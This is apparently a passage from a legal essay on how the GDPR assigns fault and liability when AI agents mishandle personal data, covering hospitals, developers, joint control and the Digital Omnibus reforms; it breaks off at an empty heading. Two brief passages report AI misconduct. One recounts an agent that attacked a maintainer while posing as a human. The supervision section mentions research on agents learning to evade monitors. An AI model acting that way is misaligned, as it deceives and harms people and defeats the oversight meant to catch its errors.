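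Authorities do not have to act on every breach, though. The CJEU's *Personal data protection* (2024), a press release on the *Land Hessen* judgment, describes a German savings bank whose employee repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on. The data protection authority saw no need to take further action. The CJEU held that an authority may refrain from acting if, for example, the controller promptly ended the breach and ensured that it would not recur. A hospital that did not know what had caused an AI agent's error would find it harder to ensure that the error would not recur.

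An authority must establish fault before it can impose a fine, and when it sets the amount it must take into account the measures the controller took under Articles 25 and 32. The maximum fine can also depend on whether the authority treats an agent's error as poor security or as a breach of a basic principle. For a breach of Article 25 or 32, the limit is €10 million or, for a business, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For a breach of the principles in Article 5, the limits are twice as high.

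To claim damages under Article 82, the person affected must show an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them. Under Article 82(3), the controller is not liable if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The CJEU describes this as fault-based liability in which fault is presumed. The burden of proof on fault is thus the reverse of that for fines, so a hospital might have to compensate a patient for an error for which no authority could fine it.

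The damage can be slight. According to *Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU's press release on the Bulgarian case, even the fear that someone may misuse one's data can count as damage. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed in November 2025 that mere loss of control can also constitute harm, although someone had misused the data in that case. But the claimant must have suffered some damage. The CJEU (2026) repeated this in a case about the right of access and added that people cannot recover damages if their own conduct was the determining cause. Because damages under the GDPR only compensate, serious fault does not increase the award.

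### One error in 5,000 cases

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI agent to send results and letters to patients. The agent handles 20,000 cases a month and, on average, discloses data to the wrong person once in 5,000 cases. The risk in any one case is only 0.02%, and nobody can tell in advance which case will go wrong. But the group should expect 20,000 ÷ 5,000 = 4 errors a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a month is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^20,000, or about 98%.

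Negligence can't mean failing to foresee a particular error, because the group would then never be negligent. It could send 48 patients' data to strangers every year, and a group ten times as large could send 480 patients' data, without either being at fault. In *MediaMarktSaturn*, the CJEU considered whether the shop's organisation took account of the risks, not whether anyone could have foreseen that particular queue-jumper.

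It would be equally strange to find negligence merely because someone foresaw that some errors would occur. The group would then be at fault every month, however careful it was, and so would any hospital whose clerks occasionally put a letter in the wrong envelope. The Bulgarian case rules this out for the security duties, because those duties do not require a controller to eliminate risk.

It is sensible to look for negligence in the group's decision to keep running the agent at this error rate with its current safeguards. Suppose a simple program could check each recipient against the patient's record before anything was sent, and that this would stop three out of four errors. The group would still expect one error a month on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one in any given month. If the program is cheap, a group that doesn't use it is negligent, even though it could not have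 foreseen any individual error. If the group has installed it and no other reasonable precaution is available, a fine for the remaining errors would be hard to justify.

Damages would work a little differently. A group without the program might argue that a particular error was among the one in four errors that the program would have missed anyway. Following *juris*, the burden of proof would fall on the group, not the patient.

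The severity of the errors also matters. Sending four HIV results to the wrong people could ruin lives, while doing the same with appointment reminders is a nuisance. The group might reasonably leave the reminders to the agent and have a person approve the most sensitive results.

It would also help to compare the agent with the staff who did the job before. If clerks sent one letter in 2,000 to the wrong person, the group used to have ten errors a month, and the agent has more than halved that number. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends in *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* (2023) that organisations document how they might compare human and algorithmic accuracy. But doing better than the clerks is not a complete defence, because the clerks may have worked under poor procedures.

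Article 24 requires controllers to review their measures, so the group has to notice when the error rate changes. If the average is still four a month, ten or more errors will occur by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. A group that sees ten and carries on as before is ignoring a fairly clear warning. Errors may also not be independent, since software often fails in the same way under the same conditions. If the agent confuses patients who share a surname and a date of birth, the group may see the pattern in the logs after a few cases and could then foresee individual errors.

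All this assumes that the group knows the error rate, which can take a lot of testing to establish. Under the ICO's guidance, the impact assessment should explain any margins of error that may affect fairness. If a high risk remains that the controller cannot sufficiently reduce, it must also consult the ICO before it starts processing. Recording an error rate of one in 5,000 is good evidence of diligence, but it also proves that the group knew what to expect. A group that never measured the rate would be no better off in a claim for damages, where it bears the burden of proof.

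### Does leniency change the duty?

Reed and colleagues describe the GDPR's duties as absolute on paper but think regulators soften them considerably in practice. Regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that an organisation that followed their guidance will only have to put a failure right for the future. Regulators also require governance systems, which can reduce risk but not remove it, so they find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. Reed and colleagues think this results in a standard of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but falls some way short of an absolute duty.

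The ICO's guidance fits this description. The ICO calls a "zero tolerance" approach to risk unrealistic and says the law does not require it. But Reed and colleagues point out that the ICO's AI guidance covers only systems from before generative AI, and that the UK regulators they studied had got no further than research papers or consultations on autonomous AI. A British hospital can therefore hardly rely on having followed guidance about agents, because its regulator has yet to issue any. The enforcement policy they quote also allows the ICO to use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases.

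A defender of the strict view would reply that a regulator's leniency does not change what the law requires. The savings bank in *Land Hessen* was not sanctioned, but that did not make its employee's snooping lawful. An enforcement policy also does not bind a patient who sues for damages.

The CJEU's rulings are also more compatible with the strict view than they might seem. The Bulgarian case and *MediaMarktSaturn* interpret the GDPR's security duties, which are expressed in terms of appropriate measures. Article 5 does not express data minimisation or purpose limitation that way. Likewise, the rule that protected the lawyer in *juris* simply requires a company to stop using a person's data for direct marketing once he objects.

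In *MediaMarktSaturn*, the German court also asked whether handing over the papers was unlawful processing under Article 6, which requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The CJEU combined this with another question and decided only whether the mistake proved the shop's measures inadequate. So it can still be argued that every misdirected letter is an infringement, because a hospital has no legal basis for sending one patient's results to another. On that reading, good safeguards could protect the hospital from a fine but would not make the disclosure lawful.

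The same disagreement arises over the clinic whose agent fetched a whole record when the doctor needed only two values. Under the minimisation principle in Article 5 alone, the excess retrieval is a breach. A supporter of the proportionate view would point to Article 25, which requires controllers to implement principles "such as data minimisation" through measures that take account of cost and the state of the art. This is a good argument about how much effort the clinic must make, but Article 25 contains no rule allowing the clinic to keep the extra data once it has made that effort.

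For sensitive data, even a duty to take appropriate measures can be very demanding. *Russmedia* (December 2025) concerned an anonymous post on an online marketplace. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the CJEU held that the marketplace's operator must design its service to prevent the unlawful publication of sensitive data in advance. A LexBlog commentary notes that the judgment relies on Articles 5(2), 24, 25 and 32 but also on very specific facts, including unusually sensitive data and severe consequences. A hospital's agent handles sensitive data all the time. If courts applied *Russmedia* to it, the proportionate view might require almost as much prevention as the strict view, though the hospital could still defend itself by proving that it had done what was possible.

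## The mismatch view: the law places the duty on someone who lacks the knowledge or the power

A hospital may be able to prove that it did everything possible only because it could do so little. It did not train the model behind its agent, does not know what the training data contained and cannot repair the model when it goes wrong. Supporters of the strict and proportionate views disagree about how much the law should require of a controller, but both assume that the duty belongs with the controller. The mismatch view holds that this assumption fails for systems that several companies help build and nobody can fully predict.

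### Purposes that nobody can state in advance

Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026), two law professors and a company lawyer, make the broadest version of the claim in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*. They argue that agents take in so much context that the distinction between personal and other data collapses, and that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an agent's intent beforehand.

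Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, and a controller must specify its purposes when it collects the data. Both steps come before the processing, so someone must be able to say beforehand what the processing is for. Suppose a patient consents to a clinic's AI agent using her records to get her an early appointment with a specialist. The agent works out that the booking desk gives priority to psychiatric cases, and mentions her old depression. She agreed to the goal, but neither she nor the clinic could have described this use of her data when she signed.

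Under the GDPR, however, the relevant purpose is the controller's, not the agent's. The AEPD says that using an agent is not a purpose in itself. The clinic wanted an early appointment, and its agent disclosed sensitive data that it did not need to get one. That disclosure fairly clearly breaches the existing principles, which suggests that they are not obsolete. If personal data can no longer be separated from other data because agents can link almost anything to a person, the GDPR covers more data than before.

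Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen write that agents revise their own goals, but Reed and colleagues think that only the user sets the goal. If Reed and colleagues are right, the controller always has at least one purpose it can state. The mismatch argument is stronger when the goal is vague. "Look after my correspondence" would cover nearly any use of nearly anyone's data, and the ICO lists the way organisations set purposes for agents among the new risks. But a purpose that wide is not a specified purpose under Article 5, so the GDPR prohibits the processing. The law therefore has no gap here, though the result may be very inconvenient and some people want legislators to change it.

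### Knowledge and control in different hands

Fraser and Suzor (2025), cited by Reed and colleagues, make a narrower argument that is harder to answer. They hold that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party simultaneously knows of a risk and can control it. Selbst (2020), also cited by Reed and colleagues, adds from negligence law that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent.

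Reed and colleagues apply this to the supply chain. The organisation that uses an AI system may be unaware of a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential. The supplier may not know about it either. Or the risk may arise only when parts from different suppliers interact, so nobody could have found it by examining any single part.

Selbst's point is weaker against a large organisation than against a single user, because an organisation can foresee a rate of errors without foreseeing any particular one, as the hospital group did when it expected four misdirected letters a month. Fraser and Suzor's principle also seems too strong as a general claim about law. Employers pay for the mistakes of staff they could not have watched, and manufacturers pay for defects they did not know about. Such rules can make sense because they push the responsible party to find out more or take more control.

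That defence assumes that the responsible party can obtain the knowledge or control it lacks. An employer can do this by training its staff, but a clinic that accepts a global company's standard terms cannot make the company reveal its test results, let alone retrain its model. A national health service might be able to get the test results. How far the principle counts against the GDPR therefore depends a good deal on each controller's bargaining power.

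Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, go further and argue that in some arrangements nobody can be accountable, however hard people try. They used 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to draw up a list of 20 conditions that produce this result, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Dutch authority warned about. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer maintainer of open-source software who had rejected its contribution. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it.

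This is a real problem, but somebody was running the agent. If the volunteer had known who, he could have asked whether that person was a controller. The law provided for a responsible party but gave no means of finding them, as is also true of an anonymous letter. Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw partly because of the incident, so a score of 17 out of 20 does not show that such arrangements are common.

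### One letter and the parties behind it

Suppose a developer trains a language model on text from the web. A software company, the deployer, builds the model into an agent that writes and sends letters based on patients' notes, and a hospital subscribes. A patient's employer asks the hospital to confirm that she is fit for work. Her notes record that her sister has Huntington's disease, and the agent includes this in the letter. The employer now knows the sister's diagnosis and, because the disease is inherited, that the patient may also be at risk.

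The developer knows the most about the model because it chose the training data, the architecture and the safeguards, and only it has the results of its internal tests. But it knows the least about the letter and has never heard of the patient. It is the controller for collecting the training data and for training the model, as developers generally accept. Even its knowledge of the model has limits. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation from August 2024, notes that models can behave in ways their developers did not plan, and that developers may be unable to guarantee a model's behaviour to their customers.

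A developer's ability to change a model after the sale depends on how it supplies the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it at any time. If customers download a copy, the developer cannot take that copy back, and a later correction reaches only those who choose to install it.

The software company decides which records and tools the agent can reach and writes its standing instructions. It may also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good letters. It understands hospital letters in general but knows little about the original training data. On the AEPD's analysis, a company that supplies a whole agent as a service is the hospital's processor. Some companies told the ICO that such a supplier remains a processor when it uses the letters to improve its own product, because its customers benefit. The ICO rejected this argument in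 *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, its reply to the consultation.

The hospital knows the patient, the employer and the reason for the letter. It can keep family history away from the agent, require a doctor to approve each letter or cancel the subscription, but it cannot change the model. It is a controller for the letters on every account. The AEPD expects it to document how the data flow and to identify every third party and its legal role. A third party's role can depend on the individual request. If the agent looks up a pharmacy's opening hours without revealing who is asking, the service that answers has no role in data protection law. A translation service that receives a patient's letter is a processor, and an insurer that receives her bill is a separate controller. An agent that picks its own tools could therefore change the hospital's list of processors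 from one letter to the next.

The sister knows nothing about this and controls none of it. If she learns of the letter, she can complain about the hospital or sue it.

This could happen without anyone being careless. The developer's testers may have preferred thorough answers, so the model learned to be thorough. The software company may have given the agent the whole record because earlier letters had left things out. The hospital may have left family history switched on because its doctors rely on it. Reed and colleagues describe failures like this, in which each choice is reasonable on its own and nobody is fully morally responsible, but the user bears all the regulatory risk.

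The hospital is less helpless than this suggests. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with many corporate members, points out in *Allocating Controllership across the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024) that even an unsophisticated deployer can use tools to assess how a model performs in its own setting. Without knowing anything about the model's training, the hospital could run 500 invented records through the agent, each with a relative's diagnosis in the notes, and count how many letters disclose the diagnosis.

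Such a test works only for failures that someone at the hospital has thought of. It can also go out of date quickly if the developer can change the model remotely, because the model the hospital tested in March may not be the one it uses in April. The AEPD lists tight control of updates among the measures a controller could adopt, but a hospital can't control updates that its supplier's supplier makes without notice. The mismatch is worst for unannounced changes and failures nobody has thought of, and much smaller for ordinary, repeated errors.

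### The British dispute over the developer's role

The ICO's consultation tried to match responsibility to influence. On its analysis, a controller is whoever actually influences the purposes and means of each processing activity, and a contract does not settle the question. Many developers offer "closed-access" models, which customers can use but not inspect or fundamentally modify. By choosing the training data, architecture and safeguards, these developers partly determine how the model will process data years later in, for example, a customer's hospital. The ICO concluded that developer and deployer would often be joint controllers. A deployer that lacks control should either obtain the information it needs from the developer or recognise that the developer controls that part of the processing.

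The ICO received 16 responses. According to the ICO's summary, developers accepted that they were controllers for training but not for what customers did afterwards. CIPL argued that deployers choose what to use a model for and whether to put personal data into it, while developers often cannot see either. It therefore regarded the two as separate controllers, one after the other. It said a deployer's lack of information is a reason for more transparency but does not affect who the controller is. One trade body warned that the stronger party in a joint arrangement could push its obligations onto the weaker one.

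In *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?*, the law firm Cripps mostly agreed with the ICO but proposed that legislators create a new type of controller for generative AI. The ICO kept its position in its December 2024 *Response to the consultation series on generative AI*, adding that joint controllers need not share every responsibility or share them equally.

CIPL has a good point about purposes. A controller determines purposes as well as means, and the developer probably has no purpose of its own in telling an employer that a patient is fit for work. It wants payment, but so does every processor. The maker of a spreadsheet program also fixes in advance how its customers can calculate wages, and nobody calls the maker a controller of their payroll data. The ICO could reply that a spreadsheet, unlike the developer's system, does not add a sister's diagnosis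 by itself.

CIPL's argument would exempt the developer from the duty because it doesn't know about the letters, while the mismatch view would reduce the hospital's burden because the hospital doesn't know about the model. If legislators accepted both arguments, the sister would have nobody to turn to. CIPL avoids this by leaving the full burden on the hospital as deployer.

The Spanish authority, the AEPD, reads nearly identical legal definitions differently from the ICO, and treats a language-model service that receives personal data during the controller's processing as a processor. The difference could decide whom the sister can sue. Under Article 82, a processor owes damages only if it broke a duty specific to processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. A joint controller can owe the whole sum unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. If it pays, it can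 recover the others' shares. The ICO's reading would give the sister a plausible claim against the developer, while under the AEPD's she could usually claim only against the hospital.

In October 2026 the ICO returned to the subject with a call for evidence on agents, which will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). It had proposed two years earlier that deployers request information, but it was still asking what developers should tell deployers so that they can work out who is a controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

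The ICO still expects controllers to comply. Richard Nevinson, one of its directors, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). But the ICO concedes in the call for evidence that policy alone cannot address many of the challenges. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026), a business adviser's commentary, reports that the ICO has acknowledged that current ways of training models make compliance technically difficult, and that it is raising the limits of the law with the government. The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data intensive technologies* likewise accepts that AI and its supply chains may test how people interpret the rules, a milder claim than saying that the rules have failed.

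### How far joint control reaches

Article 26 of the GDPR requires controllers that jointly determine the purposes and means of processing to agree which of them will meet which duties, and people can exercise their rights against any of them. The CJEU has interpreted joint control broadly, which is the best legal answer to the mismatch view because organisations that share the power can then share the duty.

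*Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) concerned a German education company with a Facebook page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. The company never saw the underlying data, but the CJEU held that it was a joint controller because opening the page had enabled Facebook to collect the data, and choosing criteria for the statistics had influenced the processing. So a developer cannot escape joint control just by showing that it never reads the hospital's letters. However, nobody doubted that Facebook was a controller, and the judgment extended responsibility from a technology company to its customer. It would more easily make a hospital answerable for what a developer does with patients' data than make a developer answerable for what a hospital does with them.

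In *Fashion ID* (2019), a German clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. As soon as a page loaded, the visitor's browser sent data to Facebook, even if the visitor had no Facebook account and never clicked the button. Although the retailer had only embedded another company's code, the CJEU held that it was a joint controller, partly because it gained publicity from the button. But the retailer was responsible only for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, because it had no part in deciding what Facebook did with them afterwards.

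Dividing the processing into stages supports CIPL's argument, because training a model and writing a letter look like different stages with different decision-makers. The CJEU also made the retailer responsible for informing visitors and, where the law required it, obtaining their consent, because the processing began when they visited its site. A developer that never meets patients would probably leave those tasks to the hospital, even if the two were joint controllers.

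*Russmedia* goes furthest towards separating responsibility from knowledge. An anonymous user of a Romanian marketplace posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The operator had not written the advertisement or known about it. The CJEU nevertheless held that the operator was a joint controller with the advertiser, because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, its terms allowed it to reuse and alter them, and it determined how they appeared.

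Like that operator, a developer that runs a model on its own servers sets the conditions under which the model handles the letters, and not knowing about a particular letter would not excuse it. If its terms also let it reuse customers' data, the comparison is close. If it processes the letters only on the software company's instructions and then deletes them, it is largely not pursuing purposes of its own, and a court could well treat it as a processor.

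The three cases probably do not cover a developer whose customers run downloaded copies of its model. In each case, the company had set up the page or website where the processing took place or began, but the developer has set up nothing comparable inside the hospital. It remains responsible for the training, and possibly for distributing personal data if the model still contains them, but it is hard to find any decision it made about the letter to the employer.

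Even where joint control applies, it helps the sister more than it helps the hospital. She can sue a second defendant, probably a richer one. The hospital becomes party to an agreement with the developer, but Article 26 does not expressly oblige the developer to disclose its test results or give notice before it changes the model.

### Duties for suppliers

Under the GDPR, a company that only makes a product is neither a controller nor a processor and has almost no duties. Recital 78 encourages such companies to design their products so that customers can comply, but recitals are not binding. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest several ways to give suppliers some responsibility while keeping the user primarily responsible.

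The mildest option is to work through contracts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the firms it regulates, when they outsource important functions, to have the supplier promise to disclose developments that could affect its performance, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. This led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms, although the FCA did not regulate the suppliers. Data protection authorities could similarly publish a list of what controllers should obtain from AI suppliers. The list would not bind suppliers, but it would make refusing more awkward.

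Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist promises about agents, because the main risk is behaviour they cannot predict. Confidentiality is another obstacle, and customers may not know what to ask for. A supplier might rewrite its terms for a bank, which is an unusually attractive customer, but decline to sell to a small clinic. Article 28 of the GDPR already requires controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. It has not solved the problem, partly because it does not cover makers that process no personal data for the customer.

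Legislators could regulate suppliers directly. Since 2025 the UK has had a regime for "critical third parties", under which the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability. A designated supplier must submit annual self-assessments, test itself against scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. Reed and colleagues think that all the major model developers may eventually qualify.

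This regime is meant to prevent the collapse of a service on which many banks depend, so nobody enforcing it would notice the letter about the sister. A data protection version would need different tests. Foreign governments might also object to British rules for their companies, and a developer with customers in fifty countries could face fifty sets of duties, some contradictory. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they train and test the models and to give information to companies that build on them. But that information is generic, because a developer can't describe the risks of a use it doesn't know about.

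That last difficulty applies to any attempt to move the whole burden up the supply chain. The duty would still fall on a party that lacks necessary knowledge, because the developer does not understand the hospital. Giving each party duties about what it does know seems more promising. The law could require a developer to disclose known failures and to announce changes to a hosted model in time for customers to repeat their tests. It could require the software company to publish which fields its agent reads, while the hospital would still decide which fields the agent may access. These duties would not help with failures that arise from an unforeseen interaction, and the hospital would remain responsible for those.

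### Supervision during operation and the price of knowing

Reed and colleagues also want systems to be supervised while they run. Reviewers would have immediate access to logs and test results, a clear way to report problems and possibly the power to suspend the system. A controller that cannot predict what its agent will do also has trouble with impact assessments, but it could at least see what the agent is doing.

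People cannot do this by reading samples. The hospital group's agent gets one case in 5,000 wrong, so a random sample of 200 letters has only about a 4% chance of containing an error. For a 95% chance, staff would have to read about 15,000. Reed and colleagues conclude that this kind of supervision requires automation. They cite the Mills Review (2026), which was carried out for the FCA and recommended that the FCA use AI agents to supervise firms.

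Suppose a program catches three of the month's four wrong letters but also flags 1% of the 20,000 or so correct ones. Staff would receive about 203 alerts a month, about 200 of them false. They could manage that number, but after weeks of false alarms a tired clerk may start to approve everything. Other objections are more serious. The monitor may itself be a learned system with unforeseen errors. Reed and colleagues cite research suggesting that training may reward agents for getting around monitors that block their goals. A complete log of an agent's work on patients' records is also another copy of those records, which the hospital must secure and eventually delete.

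Better supervision also strengthens the incentive to stay ignorant. A hospital whose monitor finds the letter about the sister has a personal data breach to assess and probably to report. If the system counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the hospital may also have to suspend it. If it does neither, it can no longer plausibly deny negligence. A hospital with no monitor has none of these problems until somebody complains. Reed and colleagues point out that knowledge gained under one area of law can create problems under another. A bank that finds bias because its financial regulator told it to look may also have proved breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. Such knowledge often comes too late to prevent the harm, but it can still establish who was responsible.

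The same incentive discourages suppliers and customers from talking to each other. If the hospital reports the letter to the software company, the company learns that its product leaks family histories and may have to warn its other customers. A company that wants to avoid learning about such problems can make its reporting form hard to find.

Authorities can reduce the penalty that a controller risks by monitoring its agent. When they set a fine, Article 83 requires them to consider whether the controller reported the infringement itself, and the ICO has promised in its enforcement policy to take self-reporting into account. Authorities can also penalise missing logs under Article 5(2), although an organisation may keep perfect logs and never read them. Neither approach protects the hospital from the sister's claim for damages, in which its own log would probably be her best evidence. A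 legislator could forbid claimants to use such logs, which would encourage monitoring but might leave the sister unable to prove that the agent had disclosed anything.

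## The case for relaxing the duties, and the laws that would do it

Supporters of relaxation want legislators to change the duties, rather than have the existing ones interpreted more leniently. They have partly succeeded in the UK, where a 2025 Act loosened the rules on automated decisions. A larger attempt is under way in the EU, where the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. This package of amendments to EU digital law would rewrite parts of the GDPR. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, must both agree before any of it becomes law.

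### Three complaints about the present law

The first complaint is that the law is uncertain. A company that trains a language model on text from the web cannot ask millions of strangers for consent, so it usually relies on another legal basis, legitimate interest. Lawyers have disputed whether that is enough, and a developer that guesses wrong finds out only after paying for the training. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, argues that writing this basis for training into the GDPR "removes significant legal uncertainty that has hindered European AI development".

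The second argument is competitiveness. The Draghi report of September 2024, on Europe's economic future, criticised the GDPR for applying indiscriminately to small and medium-sized companies (recounted in the European Law Institute's *Simpler fairer more effective*). Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council when it agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (quoted by White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Industry wanted the package to go further. *Digital omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomes it as a necessary first step but describes it as largely an administrative clean-up.

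The third complaint, that no AI developer can fully meet the rules, seems to me the best of the three. The ban in Article 9 covers data about health, religion, sexuality and similar matters. Suppose a developer collects a billion web pages, and 1% of them, or 10 million, contain such data about an identifiable person. A filter that catches 99% of these still leaves 100,000. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves does not cover what a neighbour wrote about them, so the developer breaks the law even with the filter. A defender of the strict view would reply that the developer should not train the model, but a rule that developers break however careful they are gives them little reason to build a better filter.

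The European Commission says it can answer these complaints without lowering protection. In its reply to the EU's economic and social advisory committee, it agreed that "pro-innovation regulation should be accompanied by high standards of fundamental rights protection" (European Commission, 2026).

### Legitimate interest as it stands

Article 6(1)(f) allows a controller to process data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, if it passes a three-step test. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real (making money can qualify). Second, the processing must be necessary for that interest, so the controller must use a less intrusive method if one would work as well. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the controller's interest, and children's interests weigh particularly heavily. Public authorities cannot use this basis for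 their official tasks.

A company might want to train a model to answer questions about home repairs, using posts from a public forum. At the first step, its interest is plainly legitimate. At the second, it has to ask whether it needs usernames, and it probably doesn't. At the third, it has to consider what the posters would reasonably expect and how the training could affect them. They knew that strangers would read their advice about damp, and the training is unlikely to do them much harm. If the forum were for teenagers with eating disorders, the company would probably fail the third step, and it would also have to satisfy Article 9.

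Learned systems make the third step of the legitimate interest test difficult, because the company must weigh the consequences before it knows what the model will repeat or how its customers will use it. The EDPB's opinion on AI models (2024) addresses this difficulty in discussing how controllers can justify relying on legitimate interest when they develop or deploy a model.

People can also object under Article 21. The controller must then stop using their data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override their interests. Only objections to direct marketing are unconditional.

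### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. The controller would still have to show necessity and pass the balancing test. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the controller would also have to minimise data, be transparent and give people an unconditional right to object. That right would go beyond Article 21, because the controller could not override an objection.

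National governments at first opposed Article 88c. In March 2026 Latvia argued that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality (Council of the EU, 2026). The Council's draft of 15 April rejected the article outright. Agence Europe (2026) reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, had taken a less strict position in February, favouring the article if safeguards were in place.

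Business groups were dismayed. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* of a step in entirely the wrong direction. The idea returned in a weaker form, as a non-binding recital, in a draft dated 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Tar (2026) reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* that the draft lacked support and that its sponsors withdrew it from the ambassadors' meeting that was due to approve it. Ireland then took over the negotiations, and a compromise of 3 September restored the provision.

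The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/26, where the provision is now Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the provision allows companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). The balancing test still applies because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). The Council also provides for safeguards and the Article 21 right to object whatever the legal basis.

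Article 21 normally covers only processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, so the Council's reference to it would extend the right to object to, for example, AI processing based on a contract. But Article 21 lets the controller override most objections. If the reference replaces the Commission's unconditional right, people whose data companies use for training would be worse off under the Council's text than under the Commission's.

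Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, an assessment of how the cookie rules would affect business, and a shorter wait before websites may ask again for consent to cookies, so its vote was not a defence of privacy.

Negotiations between the institutions have not begun because Parliament does not expect to adopt its position until February 2027. National leaders had called for agreement on all the omnibus packages by the end of 2026. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy. *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign website GDPR-OMNIBUS, scored the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, at −224 for privacy and those from the Greens at +17. These are campaigners'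 scores, but they suggest that Parliament may not be the stricter of the two institutions.

### Sensitive data and pseudonyms

The Omnibus addresses the complaint about the 100,000 leftover pages with a new exception to Article 9. It covers sensitive data that incidentally end up in training data even though the developer took suitable steps to keep them out. A developer that finds such data must remove them. If removal is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the developer must instead keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

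This exception is a sensible solution to a real problem and follows the logic of the proportionate view, but it does little for organisations that use AI. Under the June draft, it does not cover sensitive data that a system, once in use, receives from people or acquires directly, so the clinic whose agent opened a whole patient record could not rely on it.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Under its proposal, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if the organisation later passed it to somebody who does. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. The Council kept the present definition and added a separate article on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace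 names.

Under the Council's article, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that party passes the data to someone who can, the GDPR applies again. The June draft specifies that it applies to both of them, which closes the gap in the Commission's version. A supplier that processes the data on a controller's behalf is always subject to the GDPR.

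A developer that buys coded medical notes and cannot trace the patients would owe them no duties under the GDPR when it trains a model on the notes. But a nurse using the finished model might recognise a patient from a rare illness and a date of admission. Whether the developer has made personal data available would depend on what the model reproduces and who is using it, neither of which the developer can fully predict. The Council may have reduced uncertainty about buying data while creating some about selling the model.

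### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) bars basing such decisions on sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or there is a substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case.

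The Commission would replace the first two paragraphs and leave the others unchanged. The new text would let a controller take such a decision by solely automated means, but only on one of the same three grounds. This would turn the individual's right into a conditional permission for the controller. The practical effect may be small, because the CJEU already treats the current right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

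The change to the contract exception is larger. On a strict reading of "necessary", a bank cannot use the exception if a clerk could decide on the loan instead. The Commission would allow the exception even if a human could take the decision. A bank always has to decide whether to lend before it signs a loan agreement, so if only the decision must be necessary, and not its automation, almost every automated credit decision would qualify.

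The Council's June draft again describes Article 22 as a right of the individual, but accepts the Commission's point about contracts. Its recital leaves the exceptions for legal authorisation and consent unchanged. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, had welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. Judging by the June draft, the campaigners regained the right in form but without a good part of its substance. The October position has since superseded that draft.

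With an unpredictable system, this would move the safeguard from before the decision to after it. People who don't suspect a mistake have little reason to ask for a human review. If a bank's model wrongly refuses 200 people a month and one in ten of them asks for a review, 180 errors stand even if every review reaches the right answer.

### The British reform

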